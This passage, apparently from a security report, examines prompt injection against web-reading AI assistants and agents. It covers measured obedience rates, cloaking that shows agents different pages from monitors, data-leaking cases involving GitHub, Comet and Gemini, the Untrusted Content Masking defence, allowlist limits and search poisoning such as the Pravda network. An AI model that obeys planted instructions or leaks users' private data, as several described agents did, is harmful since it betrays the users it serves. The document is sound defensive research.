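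The researchers found injections on only 2,042 hosts across all their data, so some of the groups in these comparisons must have been very small once the hosts were divided by both topic and rank. The results support using popularity as one sign of lower risk, but not approving a domain on its rank alone.

### How often models obeyed

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the injections worked. They chose 100 at random, each with different wording, and asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing them. Every model received each page in four formats: plain text, HTML, the server's complete response and a structured snapshot of the page as a browser displays it. The researchers then read all 5,200 outputs.

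The models followed the planted instruction in 81 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was 4.2% for small models (up to 8 billion parameters) and 0.6% for the two commercial models, including GPT-5.4. It was highest for plain text, at 3.9% overall and 8.0% for small models, probably because converting a page to plain text removes the signs that a passage was hidden. A monitor should therefore scan the page's original code even if the assistant receives only the text.

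The low rates for the other formats are partly misleading because many pages were too long for the models. As a result, the models produced no usable answer in 20.3% of runs with HTML and 25.8% with the complete response. In six runs, a model flagged the injection but still followed it.

The 1.6% also reflects how crude most of these texts are. 54 templates account for 95% of the injections, and most of them are blunt commands. Ye and colleagues found that plain commands rarely worked on newer models but that text imitating a model's own reasoning often did. The summary task gave the models no tools to misuse, so it does not measure how often an agent would go on to take a harmful action.

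### Signs of growth

Google ran a similar search on several editions of Common Crawl, each with 2 to 3 billion pages, and published the results in *AI threats in the wild* (2026). It found pranks, attempts to promote businesses, warnings to AI crawlers, and a small number of attempts to steal data or delete files. One site tried to lure AI systems to a page that never finishes loading. Google saw no significant use of the more advanced data-theft methods that researchers had published in 2025.

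Google reports that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It does not give the counts, so this could be a rise from 25 cases to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. Its search also left out most social media, which it plans to study separately.

Unit 42 found a more hostile mixture in the company's own security monitoring. Attempts to make a system produce irrelevant output were the largest group, at 28.6%, but attempts to destroy data made up 14.2%. Its 12 published cases include pages written to make an agent buy running shoes or send $5,000 through a payment service. The scam advertisement was written to persuade an automated reviewer to approve it, though Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack worked on a real advertising system.

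Unit 42 does not say how many pages it examined, so its percentages describe the injections it caught, not how common injections are. The company also sells protection against these attacks. Its most useful finding for monitoring is that 37.8% of the planted prompts were in plain view, some in page footers that few people read. A program that scanned only for hidden text would have missed the visible prompts.

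### The cost of false alarms

Even a good scanner raises mostly false alarms when planted text is this rare. Let *p* be the share of pages that are affected, *f* the share of clean pages that the scanner wrongly flags and *s* the share of affected pages that it catches. Then

$$\frac{\text{false alarms}}{\text{true alarms}} = \frac{f\,(1-p)}{s\,p}$$

At the rate of about 8 affected pages per million, a scanner that catches every affected page and flags 0.1% of clean ones would raise about 8 true alarms and 1,000 false ones per million pages. At five minutes per alarm, a person would need 84 hours to check them all.

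Simple phrase matching does much better on this measure. The phrases that Khodayari and colleagues used matched 20,350 pages in Common Crawl, of which 9,676 were genuine, or 1.1 false matches for each genuine one. But exact phrases miss instructions that an attacker has reworded, and nobody knows how many such pages there were. A classifier that tries to catch reworded instructions will usually flag more clean pages too.

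Google dealt with this in three stages. It searched for known phrases, had its Gemini model judge whether each match looked out of place in the document, and had people review the remaining cases. The model in the second stage also reads planted text, so an organisation that copies this design should give the model no tools and accept only a fixed set of answers from it.

False alarms are hardly a problem for the furniture company's 200 approved pages. If 20 pages change each day and the program scans only those, a scanner that flags 0.1% of clean pages will raise about one false alarm every 50 days. The ratio of false to true alarms would still be 124 to one if these pages were as risky as the average web page, but one employee can deal with all of the alarms. The company could even use a scanner that flags 5% of clean pages, which would raise about one false alarm a day, compared with 50,000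 on a million pages.

The average rate may also be wrong for the pages an assistant opens, because a crawl counts each page once, however many assistants read it. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, the security company Zscaler documented two campaigns in which attackers first pushed their pages up the search results.

### When the monitor sees a different page

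Cloaking, in which a site serves different pages to different visitors, can defeat the entire monitoring process. Scammers have long used it to hide scam pages from security companies by showing them a harmless page instead. Invernizzi, Thomas and colleagues studied how cloaking hinders programs that search the web for malicious sites in *Cloak of Visibility*.

A server can recognise a visitor by its user agent, the name that browsers and crawlers send with each request. It can also check whether the visitor's IP address belongs to a known company, or use scripts on the page to examine the browser. According to *Cloaker Catcher* (2017), lists of crawlers' IP addresses are easy to find online, and some commercial cloaking tools update theirs regularly. An attacker can show the planted page only to the AI assistant and the clean one to everyone else, including the monitor. The invented coffee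 shop fooled Claude this way.

In *A Whole New World*, Zychlinski (2025) tested the idea on Cursor, a programming assistant. People who opened his test page saw ordinary technical documentation, while the assistant received a demand to identify itself with a secret key from the user's computer. The attack succeeded with each of three models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. He does not report how many attempts he made, and all three models date from 2025.

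*OpenAI’s new browser Atlas falls for AI-targeted Cloaking Attack* (2025), by the AI security company SPLX, describes a test with a fictional job and five candidates, each with a CV on a separate web page. For one candidate, the server gave AI visitors a CV with grander job titles and achievements. OpenAI's Atlas browser gave her 88 points out of 100 and ranked her first. When the researchers gave the same model the CVs that people see, as local files, she scored 26 and came last. The other four candidates received the same scores both times, which suggests that the altered CV caused the difference. The test was small and SPLX sells defences, but the server only had to check the name given by the visiting software. The altered CV contained no instructions, so a scan for suspicious phrases would have found nothing.

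A monitor can look for cloaking by fetching each page as several kinds of visitor and comparing the copies.

| How the monitor fetches the page | Cloaking it can reveal | Cloaking it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Once as a browser and once under the assistant's name | Sites that check only the name | Sites that check the IP address or a signature |
| From several networks, including home connections | Sites that recognise the monitor's usual IP address | Sites that look for the assistant's own IP addresses |
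| Through the assistant itself | Sites that recognise the assistant by any of these means | Sites that show the bad page only at certain times or to certain users |

A difference between two copies doesn't prove cloaking, because many legitimate pages change on every visit. *Detecting Cloaking in Web Pages* (2006) describes a method that compares up to four copies, two fetched as a browser and two as a crawler. It checks whether the browser copies differ from the crawler copies more than copies of the same kind differ from each other. To save work, it first fetches one copy of each kind, and fetches the other two only if those differ. In a test on hand-labelled pages, 93% of the pages it flagged were cloaked, and it caught 85% of the cloaked pages. On a list where cloaking is rarer than in that test, a larger share of the flagged pages would be false alarms.

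Imitating an AI assistant is harder than imitating an earlier search engine. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026) lists a header called Signature-Agent among the traits that identify OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. The header belongs to a scheme called Web Bot Auth, in which a bot signs part of each request with a cryptographic key so that websites can verify who sent it. An outside monitor does not have OpenAI's key, so a site that checks the signature can reliably tell the monitor from the real agent. A dishonest site can use this check to cloak, serving the agent different content from what the monitor sees.

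A site could still recognise a monitor that copies an agent's browser perfectly but behaves differently on the page. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) recorded seven browsing agents and 56 students as they booked flights, shopped and used a forum on a test site. Agents that shared a browser setup were hard to tell apart by the browser alone, but their typing, scrolling and mouse movements distinguished them from people and from each other. For example, some agents pasted whole answers into forms, and some clicked buttons without first moving the mouse towards them.

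Sometimes the company doesn't know which visitor to imitate. In *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (2026), researchers put unique markers on their own pages and looked for them in chatbots' answers. The markers showed which visitor had collected the text. Grok and Qwen repeated text that had gone to visitors calling themselves Googlebot or an ordinary Chrome browser. A monitor that tested only the publicly known names of AI crawlers would not have requested those copies.

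The assistant may also answer from a copy of the page that was fetched earlier. According to *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026), AI search agents reuse processed pages across accounts, and the user receives only the answer. If the attacker has since restored the clean page, anyone who fetches it again will find nothing wrong, even though the assistant is still using the malicious version.

The most reliable approach is to scan the copy that the assistant is about to read, compare it with the approved version and keep it for later investigation. The scanner needs no disguise, because the site has already sent the page meant for the assistant. The furniture company can do this if it runs the fetching tool itself. If it uses a hosted search service that returns only an answer and a list of links, it never receives the page and has to rely on the provider's checks.

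## Untrusted text on trusted sites

An allowlist approves a whole domain, but many approved domains publish text written by unvetted users. Monitoring the domain more closely does little to catch planted instructions, because new comments from strangers are normal on a forum. On more than a third of the websites where Khodayari and colleagues found planted instructions, someone other than the site's operator had written them.

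### Who can write, and what the assistant receives

| Source | Who can write there | What the assistant receives |
|---|---|---|
| A code project's README (its introductory page) | The project's maintainers | The raw file, including notes the site does not display |
| Bug reports and comments on the project | Anyone with an account | The raw text, with anything hidden in it |
| Forum | Any member | Comments, including those a reader has to click to reveal |
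| Online shop | The shop, outside sellers and customers | Product details and reviews on one page |
| Encyclopedia with open editing | Almost anyone, with checks afterwards | Whichever version is live at that moment |
| Shared documents | Anyone with editing rights, and anyone who shares a file with the user | The full text, whatever its size or colour |
| Calendar | Anyone who can send an invitation | The event's title and description |
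| Mailbox | Anyone who knows the address | The message and often its attachments |

The last three are easy to overlook because they look like the user's own data. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* concerns connectors, which let ChatGPT search services such as Google Drive on a user's behalf. The Decoder's *An invisible prompt in a Google Doc made ChatGPT access data* reports that an attacker only had to share a document with the victim. An instruction in the document, written in tiny white letters, made ChatGPT access other data in the victim's Drive.

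Calendars and email have the same weakness. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) studies attacks on assistants built on Google's Gemini model. The researchers report on their project page that text planted in an invitation could make an assistant delete the user's events, leak emails through the browser and open the windows of a flat. The EchoLeak attack on Microsoft's Copilot started with an ordinary email.

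The best count of such text comes from GitHub, where programmers publish and discuss code. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, searched 142.7 million bug reports, proposed code changes and comments for hidden text aimed at AI systems. They found 2,281 cases. Two thirds were notes that programmers had left for their own project's agents, and only 43 were attacks, meaning text that tried to turn someone else's agent against that person's interests.

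Of the 43 attacks, 39 were in issues, which are bug reports and requests that any account can file. More than half were addressed to an agent that the project ran. Nine used the real names of that agent's tools or output fields, so the attackers had studied the project's set-up first. The most common aim was to steal passwords and access keys. Nakibly and Babo replayed the attacks offline against five models. One small, fast model carried out 19% of them, and none worked after the researchers removed the hidden HTML comments.

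One attack in 3.3 million items is a low rate, but the study did not count instructions in plain view. The projects' notes to their own agents are also a risk. Ten projects used these notes to record approvals or skipped checks, and anyone who can comment could forge such a note.

### The GitHub case

A GitHub user can keep some repositories (project folders) public and others private. In *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), the security company Invariant Labs reports a test in which its researchers connected Claude 4 Opus to an account through GitHub's official tool server. They planted instructions in an issue on a public repository, then asked Claude to look at the open issues. Claude read the planted text, fetched information from the account's private repositories and published it in a proposed code change that anyone could read. The leak included the names of private projects, the user's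 salary and a plan to move to South America.

The tool server was genuine, and the account had permission to read everything Claude fetched. A domain allowlist would have permitted every step, because the instruction arrived and the data left through GitHub.

For this reason, Invariant Labs argues that GitHub cannot solve the problem on its servers alone. It recommends that operators use software outside the model to restrict an agent to one repository per session, which would have stopped this leak, and that they monitor the agent's tool calls. Invariant sells software for both. Claude's desktop program asked the user to confirm each tool call by default, but Invariant notes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop checking the calls.

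GitHub has since added several protections. In August, GitHub (2025) began blocking tool calls to public repositories that contain an exposed secret such as an access key. This check would probably have missed much of the leak, because a salary does not look like an access key. In December, GitHub (2025) made its tool server strip invisible characters and other hidden text from issues and proposed changes by default.

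It also introduced an optional lockdown mode, which filters sources by author instead of domain. In public repositories, the agent receives text only from people with push access (permission to change the project's files). This stops the attack Invariant demonstrated, unless the attacker takes over a trusted contributor's account.

An author filter doesn't help when an agent's job is to read what strangers write. According to GitHub's guide, a project can switch lockdown mode off for jobs such as sorting new issues and detecting spam. Agents that sort issues are also the most common target, with 17 of the 43 attacks in the GitHub census addressed to them.

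### The Comet case

Comet is a web browser from the AI company Perplexity, with an assistant that can act on any site where the user is logged in. *Agentic Browser Security* describes a July 2025 attack on Comet by Chaikin and Sahib, two employees of Brave, a competing browser maker. They hid instructions in a Reddit comment behind a spoiler tag, which conceals text until a reader clicks on it.

When the user asked Comet to summarise the page, the assistant went to the user's Perplexity account and found the email address. It then requested a login code, read it in the user's Gmail and posted the address and code as a reply to the Reddit comment. An attacker could use them to take over the account.

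An allowlist of Reddit, Perplexity and Gmail would not have prevented any of this. A check for private data in web addresses would not have either, because the assistant published the data as an ordinary comment. Browsers normally stop one website from reading another's data, but here the assistant moved between sites with the user's access rights.

Perplexity made a first fix two days after the report, and Chaikin and Sahib found it incomplete the next day. A test on 13 August suggested that the flaw was gone, but further tests after they published their findings on 20 August showed that Perplexity still had not fully fixed it. In October, Brave's *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* (2025) reported that Comet could also be attacked through text in screenshots, and that the browser Fellou had a related flaw.

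Their recommendations concern the browser more than the source. They say the browser should separate the user's request from page text, check each planned action against that request, and ask the user before doing anything sensitive, such as sending an email. They also question whether an assistant needs access to someone's mailbox to summarise a Reddit discussion. OpenAI adopted several of the recommendations in its Atlas browser, according to *Prompt injections in agentic browsers*, a later page by one of the two.

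### Chrome's warning about trusted tools

A website can also offer an agent functions to call, such as a product search, instead of making it read the page. WebMCP is a proposed standard for such tools in the browser. Chrome for Developers (2026), Google's documentation for programmers, warned in June that tools on "otherwise trustworthy sites" can return malicious instructions inside third-party data such as user comments. A reviewer who checked the site and the tool's description would find nothing wrong with either.

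The guidance recommends limiting the length of each tool response, asking the user to confirm important actions, and allowing access only to sites the task requires. Google has built a similar site restriction into Chrome's own agent. Like an allowlist, it works on whole sites, so it can stop an agent that is reading Reddit from accessing the user's bank, but it cannot block individual Reddit comments.

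A finer measure depends on the site's owner. Chrome for Developers (2026) advises owners to attach the label `untrustedContentHint` to any tool that returns users' text or data from elsewhere. The label applies to the whole tool, so a product description and its reviews get the same label if one tool returns both. The label has no effect unless the agent's software acts on it. If the software only tells the model to be careful, protection depends on the model respecting the label, which Ye and colleagues found models do unreliably.

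### Hiding what the owner cannot vouch for

Untrusted Content Masking (UCM) removes strangers' text from a page before the agent sees it. Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*, treat content as untrusted if the site's owner cannot vouch for it. This includes reviews, comments and listings that a shop takes from other sellers.

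The method uses the structure of the page, which a browser represents as a tree of elements called the Document Object Model. A heading, a button and a review are separate branches of this tree. A site usually builds every review from the same template, so one rule can identify them all without anyone reading them. Nikolić and colleagues needed only 15 to 30 rules per site for Reddit, Booking.com and the code-hosting platform GitLab.

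The site's owner uses these rules to mark the untrusted elements. When the page loads, a script hides each marked element and shows a placeholder with a name and number, such as `review:3`. It does the same for marked elements that appear later. The agent works from screenshots, so it sees the menus, prices and buttons as usual, with placeholders where the reviews would be.

If the agent needs information from a hidden element, it sends a question to a second, isolated model, called the quarantined model. The agent names the element and specifies one of five forms for the answer:

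- yes or no
- a whole number within a set range
- a decimal number within a set range
- a date
- one choice from a list of up to ten options

The quarantined model reads the element, writes a short explanation and gives its answer. The software discards the explanation and passes the answer on only if it has the specified form. The agent can ask about each element at most five times per task. Without a limit, it could reconstruct a planted instruction letter by letter through multiple-choice questions.

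The researchers assume that planted text can take complete control of the quarantined model. Even then, the model can only return something like "yes" or "4", and neither can carry an instruction to open another website. This restriction guarantees that strangers' text cannot give the agent new instructions, but the answers may still be false.

### A shopping example

Suppose the furniture company's buyer asks an agent to order a wood oil if people who used it outdoors gave it at least 4 out of 5 on average. The shop shows an average for all customers, which the agent can read because the shop calculated it. The shop doesn't show a separate average for outdoor use, so the agent has to read the reviews.

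The page contains five reviews, all masked. For each one, the agent asks whether the reviewer used the oil outdoors (yes or no) and what score they gave (a whole number from 1 to 5).

| Placeholder | Used outdoors? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| `review:0` | Yes | 4 |
| `review:1` | No | 5 |
| `review:2` | Yes | 1 |
| `review:3` | Yes | 4 |
| `review:4` | Yes | 5 |

The four outdoor scores average 3.5, so the agent does not order the oil.

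Now suppose that the seller wrote the last review, and that it contains an instruction to buy the oil immediately. An unprotected agent might obey. Here the quarantined model reads the instruction, and the most it can do for the seller is answer "yes" and "5". That raises the average from 3.0 to 3.5, which is still not enough. If the seller plants *m* such reviews, the average becomes

$$\frac{4 + 1 + 4 + 5m}{3 + m}$$

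which reaches 4 when *m* is 3. Three planted reviews would therefore be enough to get the order. They would not even need to contain instructions, because three ordinary fake reviews with five stars would have the same effect.

Nikolić and colleagues point out that an attacker must control a substantial share of the reviews to shift such an average, because the quarantined model starts afresh for each review, so an instruction in one cannot change how it reads the next. This protects a product well if it has 2,000 reviews, but not if it has only three.

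### What the tests found

The researchers first built ten websites, including a bank, a shop, a forum and a job board, and set ten tasks on each. Half the tasks, such as sorting products by name, needed only the trusted parts of a page, and the other half needed masked text. Three agents, based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, attempted the tasks.

Masking did not reduce the agents' success on either kind of task. It raised the median cost per task to between 1.05 and 1.84 times that of an unprotected agent, with larger increases on tasks that needed masked text. About 15% of tasks became cheaper, which the researchers attribute to less clutter on the screen. The people who designed the defence also built the pages and marked every element correctly, so these sites suited the method.

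GitLab was a harder test because it is a real platform with a complicated layout. The researchers added the marks themselves and used 41 types of task from WebArena, an existing benchmark for web agents. The agents solved most of them, but the models labelled four types unsolvable because the answer was free text, such as a contributor's name or email address. The researchers then let the quarantined model return text if the user approved it first, and the success rate rose to that of the unprotected agents.

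This exception makes security depend on the user's attention. In the tests, the user would see the question, the hidden content and the proposed answer, which is more than many confirmation boxes show. But someone who clicks "Always Allow" for tool calls may approve these answers with as little attention.

None of these tests included attacks. Nikolić and colleagues ran a separate test on GitLab with Claude Sonnet 4 and 12 attack goals, such as deleting a project or adding an outsider to it. They took the goals from the WASP benchmark but strengthened its attacks, because the originals no longer worked on recent models.

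| Defence | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 17% |
| A defensive prompt | 8% |
| UCM | 0% |
| UCM with one element wrongly marked as trusted | 6% |

With so few goals, the first two figures are each uncertain by about eight percentage points. The 0% follows from the design, because the agent never received the planted text. The last row is more informative about real use. Mismarking just the element that contained the attack made UCM about as weak as the defensive prompt.

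### When the owner has not marked the page

Few sites carry such marks today, so the researchers tested whether a model could supply them. They first removed all visible text from the page, leaving only its structure and the length of each passage, so that a comment could not instruct the model to mark it as trusted. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then proposed rules for finding untrusted elements, and the researchers compared the resulting marks with their own.

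| Site | Correctly hidden | Hidden unnecessarily | Untrusted but left visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 99.3% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| Booking.com | 78.4% | 15.8% | 5.8% |
| GitLab | 72.4% | 19.2% | 8.5% |

The percentages refer to types of element, such as review texts or user names, rather than individual comments. Hiding a type unnecessarily makes the agent ask an extra question, but a type wrongly left visible lets any attacker on the site write text that the agent will read. For Booking.com and GitLab, automatic marking therefore makes attacks harder without providing the guarantee. The marking was almost perfect on Reddit, but three sites are too few to predict how well the method would work elsewhere.

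### How far to trust the owner

UCM relies on the site's owner being honest and not putting hostile text in the parts of the page that stay visible. Nikolić and colleagues defend this assumption by noting that about 3,000 domains account for half of all internet traffic, and that most are run by established organisations with a strong interest in not compromising their own content. They suggest using UCM with an allowlist, and weaker defences on other sites. The two measures complement each other because the allowlist picks out sites whose owners are trusted, and masking removes content those owners cannot vouch for.

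The evidence that site owners are honest is mixed. Site operators planted most of the instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found, though few of these aimed to steal data. UCM does not mask text that the owner wrote.

READMEs are a better test of well-known projects, because the maintainers write them for visitors. Among the two million most popular repositories, Nakibly and Babo found hidden text for AI agents in the READMEs of 107. Only four of these contained attacks, and there were only two different attacks, each found in two copies of a project. Another 80 had text meant to influence what visitors' agents write. Outright attacks by owners seem to be very rare on popular projects, while attempts to steer an agent in the owner's favour are more common.

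Marks and labels supplied by a site have the same limit. Huang (2025) notes in *Privacy and security considerations for WebMCP* that the website itself can be the source of an injection in a tool's output. The documentation for agent-browser, a browsing tool for AI agents, warns that filtering by domain cannot stop a site from misrepresenting what its tools do. An attacker who breaks into an honest owner's site can also write in the trusted parts of the page or remove the marks from the untrusted parts.

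### Correct in form but false

An answer in the required form may still be wrong. Nikolić and colleagues examined this by having Claude Sonnet 4.6 play an attacker who could make the quarantined model return any permitted answer. Two of the attacks it devised on GitLab could cause real harm, but most only wasted the agent's time, for instance by reporting that a completed action had failed.

In one of these attacks, a user asks the agent to invite a colleague to a particular project. The project names are masked, so the agent checks each one in turn with the quarantined model and stops at the first "yes". If the attacker has a project near the top of the list and can get a false "yes" for it, the agent invites the colleague to the wrong project. The other attack used a similar trick with user names to add the wrong person to a project. Both are difficult, because the attacker has to guess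 the task in advance and get a wrong answer from the quarantined model using only a name.

The researchers suggest asking about all the candidates at once and treating more than one "yes" as a sign of tampering. This works when the genuine item is also on the list and only one answer can be right.

It does not help with a single value that can't be compared with others. One banking task in the tests was to find a shop's account number in past transactions and send the shop $100. If an attacker could alter that record, a false account number would also pass the check on the answer's form, and the agent would make the requested payment to the wrong account. To catch this, the software would need to keep an integrity label on the number and require confirmation before using it in a payment.

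## Why allowlists fall short when a system searches the open web

Someone can approve a site, monitor it or mask its reviews only if they know in advance which sites the assistant will read. Some jobs meet that condition. Vardanyan (2025), in *Building Browser Agents*, gives the example of an agent that copies records from a company's customer database into Salesforce, a sales application, and argues that the software should restrict the agent's network access to those two sites. The job requires no other sites, so a strict list doesn't limit the agent's work, and it keeps the agent away from any page an attacker sets up elsewhere.

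Suppose the furniture company's buyer asks a research assistant to find a new supplier of rubberwood in a country where the company has never bought timber. The useful pages might be a provincial forestry register, a sawmill's website and a local newspaper's report on a strike. Nobody at the company had heard of these sites before the search, so nobody could have approved them. An allowlist that keeps out attackers by blocking unknown sites would block these pages too.

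### What a short list would lose

The pages that AI search tools cite give a rough idea of how much such a list would exclude. *Synthetic Sources?* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2026) put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The answers cited 26,266 different pages on 7,675 domains. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) asked 120 questions on each of ten platforms, four English-language and six Chinese.

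Two other studies compared cited sites with lists of the million most popular domains. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) used the Tranco ranking, and *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) used Cisco's list, which ranks domains by how often computers look them up.

| Sites on the list | What the list would leave out | Study |
|---|---|---|
| The 25 domains cited most across four tools | 76.2% of citations | Allaham and Diakopoulos |
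| The 20 domains each platform cites most | 29.2% of citations (Wenxin) to 79.5% (DeepSeek) | Liu and colleagues |
| Tranco's top million | 14–19% of cited sites, depending on the tool | *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* |
| Cisco's top million | 23.3% of the domains in Google's AI Overviews | *The Rise of AI Search* |

The first two rows make the short lists look better than they are, because the lists use the most-cited domains from the same answers being counted. A list drawn up before the questions were asked would probably do worse. Reviewing more sites helps little, since 59.1% of the domains that Allaham and Diakopoulos found appeared only once. Covering those domains would have meant assessing about 4,500 sites for one citation each.

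An allowlist built for one tool also suits other tools poorly. On average, any two of the platforms that Liu and colleagues tested shared only about seven of their 20 most-cited domains. *Scoring With the Engine* (2026) compared the exact pages that four tools cited for the same questions. Even on the question where they agreed most, the average overlap between two tools was under 3%.

Some platforms would lose much less. *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026) found that one site supplied 27.1% of the sources in Baidu's AI answers, compared with 6.6% for Google in Chinese and 5.5% in English. But this concentration is not evidence that the sources are good. Liu and colleagues found that Wenxin, Baidu's assistant, gave 24.4% of its citations to sites Baidu owns, nearly 14 times the share those sites received on other platforms.

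Losing a citation does not always mean losing the answer, because a page on the allowlist may state the same fact. Allaham and Diakopoulos, and Liu and colleagues, counted citations but did not rerun their questions with a restricted list, so the effect on the answers could be considerably smaller than the table suggests.

A short allowlist would also exclude many pages that a reader would not miss. Allaham and Diakopoulos ran 19,154 of the cited pages through a detector of machine-written text, which flagged about 16%. They treat this as a lower bound because the detector had missed nearly a third of the articles in a trial on sites known for such text. The top 25 domains supplied only 2.9% of the flagged pages. A list that short would therefore seem to exclude most of the mass-produced pages as well as useful ones like the sawmill's, although machine-written text can also be accurate.

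### The chance of meeting a bad page

Without a list, the risk depends on how common contaminated pages are and how many pages the assistant reads. Let *c* be the share of pages that are contaminated and *n* the number of pages the assistant reads for one task. If each page is an independent draw, it is clean with probability 1 − *c*, and all *n* pages are clean with probability (1 − *c*)ⁿ. The chance of meeting at least one bad page is therefore

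$$P = 1 - (1 - c)^n$$

Fifty pages is realistic for a thorough search, since Grok cited an average of 52 sources per question in the tests by Liu and colleagues. The values of *c* below are illustrative.

| Share of contaminated pages (*c*) | Pages read (*n*) | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 (1 in 1,000) | 50 | about 4.9% |
| 0.0001 (1 in 10,000) | 50 | about 0.5% |

When *c* is small, the chance is close to *n* times *c*, so reading half as many pages roughly halves it. ChatGPT cited 12.6 sources per question in the same tests. With that many pages, the 4.9% would fall to about 1.3%. But a tool may open pages it does not cite, so citation counts can understate *n*.

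Khodayari and colleagues found planted instructions on about 8 pages per million. At that rate, the chance of reading at least one such page among 50 is only 0.04%. Nobody has a comparable figure for pages that contain only false claims. The formula also gives only the chance of reading a bad page, and the model may ignore what it reads there.

### When the attacker chooses the question

The formula's weakest assumption is that bad pages are spread evenly. Suppose attackers target one subject in 1,000, such as rubberwood suppliers, and plant a tenth of the pages about it, while every other subject is clean. The average share of planted pages is still 1 in 10,000, so the formula gives a 0.5% risk for every search. But a buyer searching for rubberwood suppliers has a 99.5% chance of meeting a planted page, and searches on the clean subjects carry no risk.

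Liu and colleagues tested how easily an ordinary publisher can get AI search tools to cite invented material. They wrote articles about a made-up concept and posted them on nine public platforms that these tools often cite. The articles contained invented phrases and figures so that the researchers could recognise their own text in an answer. Within seven days, eight of the ten AI search platforms in the test had cited the articles.

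| Subject of the planted articles | Later answers that cited them | Later answers that repeated their invented details |
|---|---|---|
| An invented concept | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| An invented product | 36.4% | 4.7% |
| An opinion on a topic people already discuss | 18.8% | 3.5% |

The percentages cover only answers from the day a platform first cited the articles, so they exclude platforms that never cited them. The researchers repeated the test with ten more invented topics, and nine produced a citation or a repeated detail.

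The weak result for the opinion topic suggests that existing pages on a subject dilute planted ones. A false claim about a provincial sawmill may face none of the thousands of competing pages that a claim about a famous product would. The invented product complicates this explanation, because nobody had written about it either. The questions about it were requests for comparisons and buying advice, so pages about real products may have filled the answers. The researchers say they cannot isolate a single cause.

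One experiment compared publishing platforms using five pairs of matching articles about obscure locations. In each pair, one article went on a platform that AI search tools often cite and the other on a platform that they rarely or never cite. The article on the often-cited platform showed up first every time. On the other platforms, it took 20 posts at best to get noticed, and a self-hosted blog got no citation within a week even after 40 posts.

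An allowlist based on past citations would have admitted the platforms that worked and blocked the blog, which did not. On average, 12.7 of each AI search platform's 20 most-cited domains let ordinary users publish. The researchers tried to open accounts and post on 22 publishing platforms, and found low or medium barriers to both on 15 of them.

Companies already sell this service as "generative engine optimisation". The researchers paid one vendor $14 to promote an invented research topic. Within half an hour the vendor had put up 13 posts on five sites, using accounts with a history of unrelated commercial posts. An hour later the Chinese assistant Doubao cited one of the posts and repeated its invented details. This single purchase shows roughly what such services charge, but not how often they succeed.

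Taking the text down does not help immediately. When the researchers deleted their articles after 11 days, Doubao kept citing the invented concept for the remaining four days of the test.

### The Pravda network

None of those articles contained an instruction to the model. The best-known campaign of this kind is the Pravda network, which VIGINUM, a French government agency, exposed in February 2024 under the name Portal Kombat. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a multilingual language model, describes more than 190 websites that spread pro-Russian propaganda across Europe in several languages. They published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently more to flood language models' training data than to reach human readers, a tactic critics call "LLM grooming".

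NewsGuard, which rates news sites, tested ten leading chatbots in March 2025 on 15 false claims that the network had spread. It asked about each claim in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from someone who wanted to spread it. The chatbots repeated the false claim in about a third of the 450 answers.

An ordinary user would not see that rate, because two of the three styles push the chatbot towards the false claim. A repeated claim may also have come from Russian state media, which spread many of the same stories, rather than from the network. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues published a much lower estimate in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review in August 2025. Of 416 answers from four chatbots, 5% repeated a false claim and 8% referred to the network's sites, often while describing the claim as unverified or disputed.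 They found little evidence of successful grooming. They think chatbots cite these sites mainly on subjects with few reliable pages, which researchers call data voids.

Their study was small too, and both studies tested chatbots since replaced by newer models, so neither percentage should be applied to current assistants. The disagreement over the cause still matters to a defender. If the network works through training data, developers have to filter that data, but if it works through data voids, a tool that blocks the network's sites may find nothing to replace them. The two explanations are compatible, and the experiments by Liu and colleagues show that someone can exploit a data void within days without touching training data.

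Results can also differ between languages. In *Friend or Foe?*, Kamińska and Klynina (2026) questioned four open models about ten disputed Russian narratives of the war in Ukraine. The models shared a base model but had further training for different language communities. The model adapted for Ukrainian resisted the narratives least when the questions were in Russian, and the one adapted for Russian rejected them most firmly. An audit in English alone could miss such differences.

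### How a claim gains a better source

A list can exclude the Pravda network's own sites once somebody has identified them, but the network's claims can spread to other sites. *SWARM* (2026), a dataset of Russian propaganda in search results, refers to a March 2025 report in which the Digital Forensic Research Lab found the Pravda network cited on Wikipedia and the social network X.

Commercial claims can take the same route. Suppose a sawmill falsely states on its website that its wood treatment has passed a safety test. A respected trade magazine repeats the claim in a contributed article, and a volunteer adds it to an encyclopedia entry, citing the magazine. The research assistant opens the magazine and the encyclopedia, finds that two reputable sites agree, and never visits the sawmill's page.

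Every source check works as designed here. The assistant correctly records where each passage came from, and both sites deserve their ratings. But the ratings describe how reliable each publisher usually is, and the false statement came from the sawmill. To catch it, the system would have to follow the references back and identify the sawmill as the source of both. If the magazine did not say where it got the information, the system cannot trace it, and the buyer has to ask the laboratory that supposedly ran the test.

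Little-covered subjects are also more exposed to this, because fewer readers know enough to correct the encyclopedia entry and there may be no independent page that contradicts it.

### Blocklists and reputation rankings

A blocklist preserves coverage and works reasonably well against a known campaign. TildeOpen's developers removed domains under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network, from their Russian-language training text.

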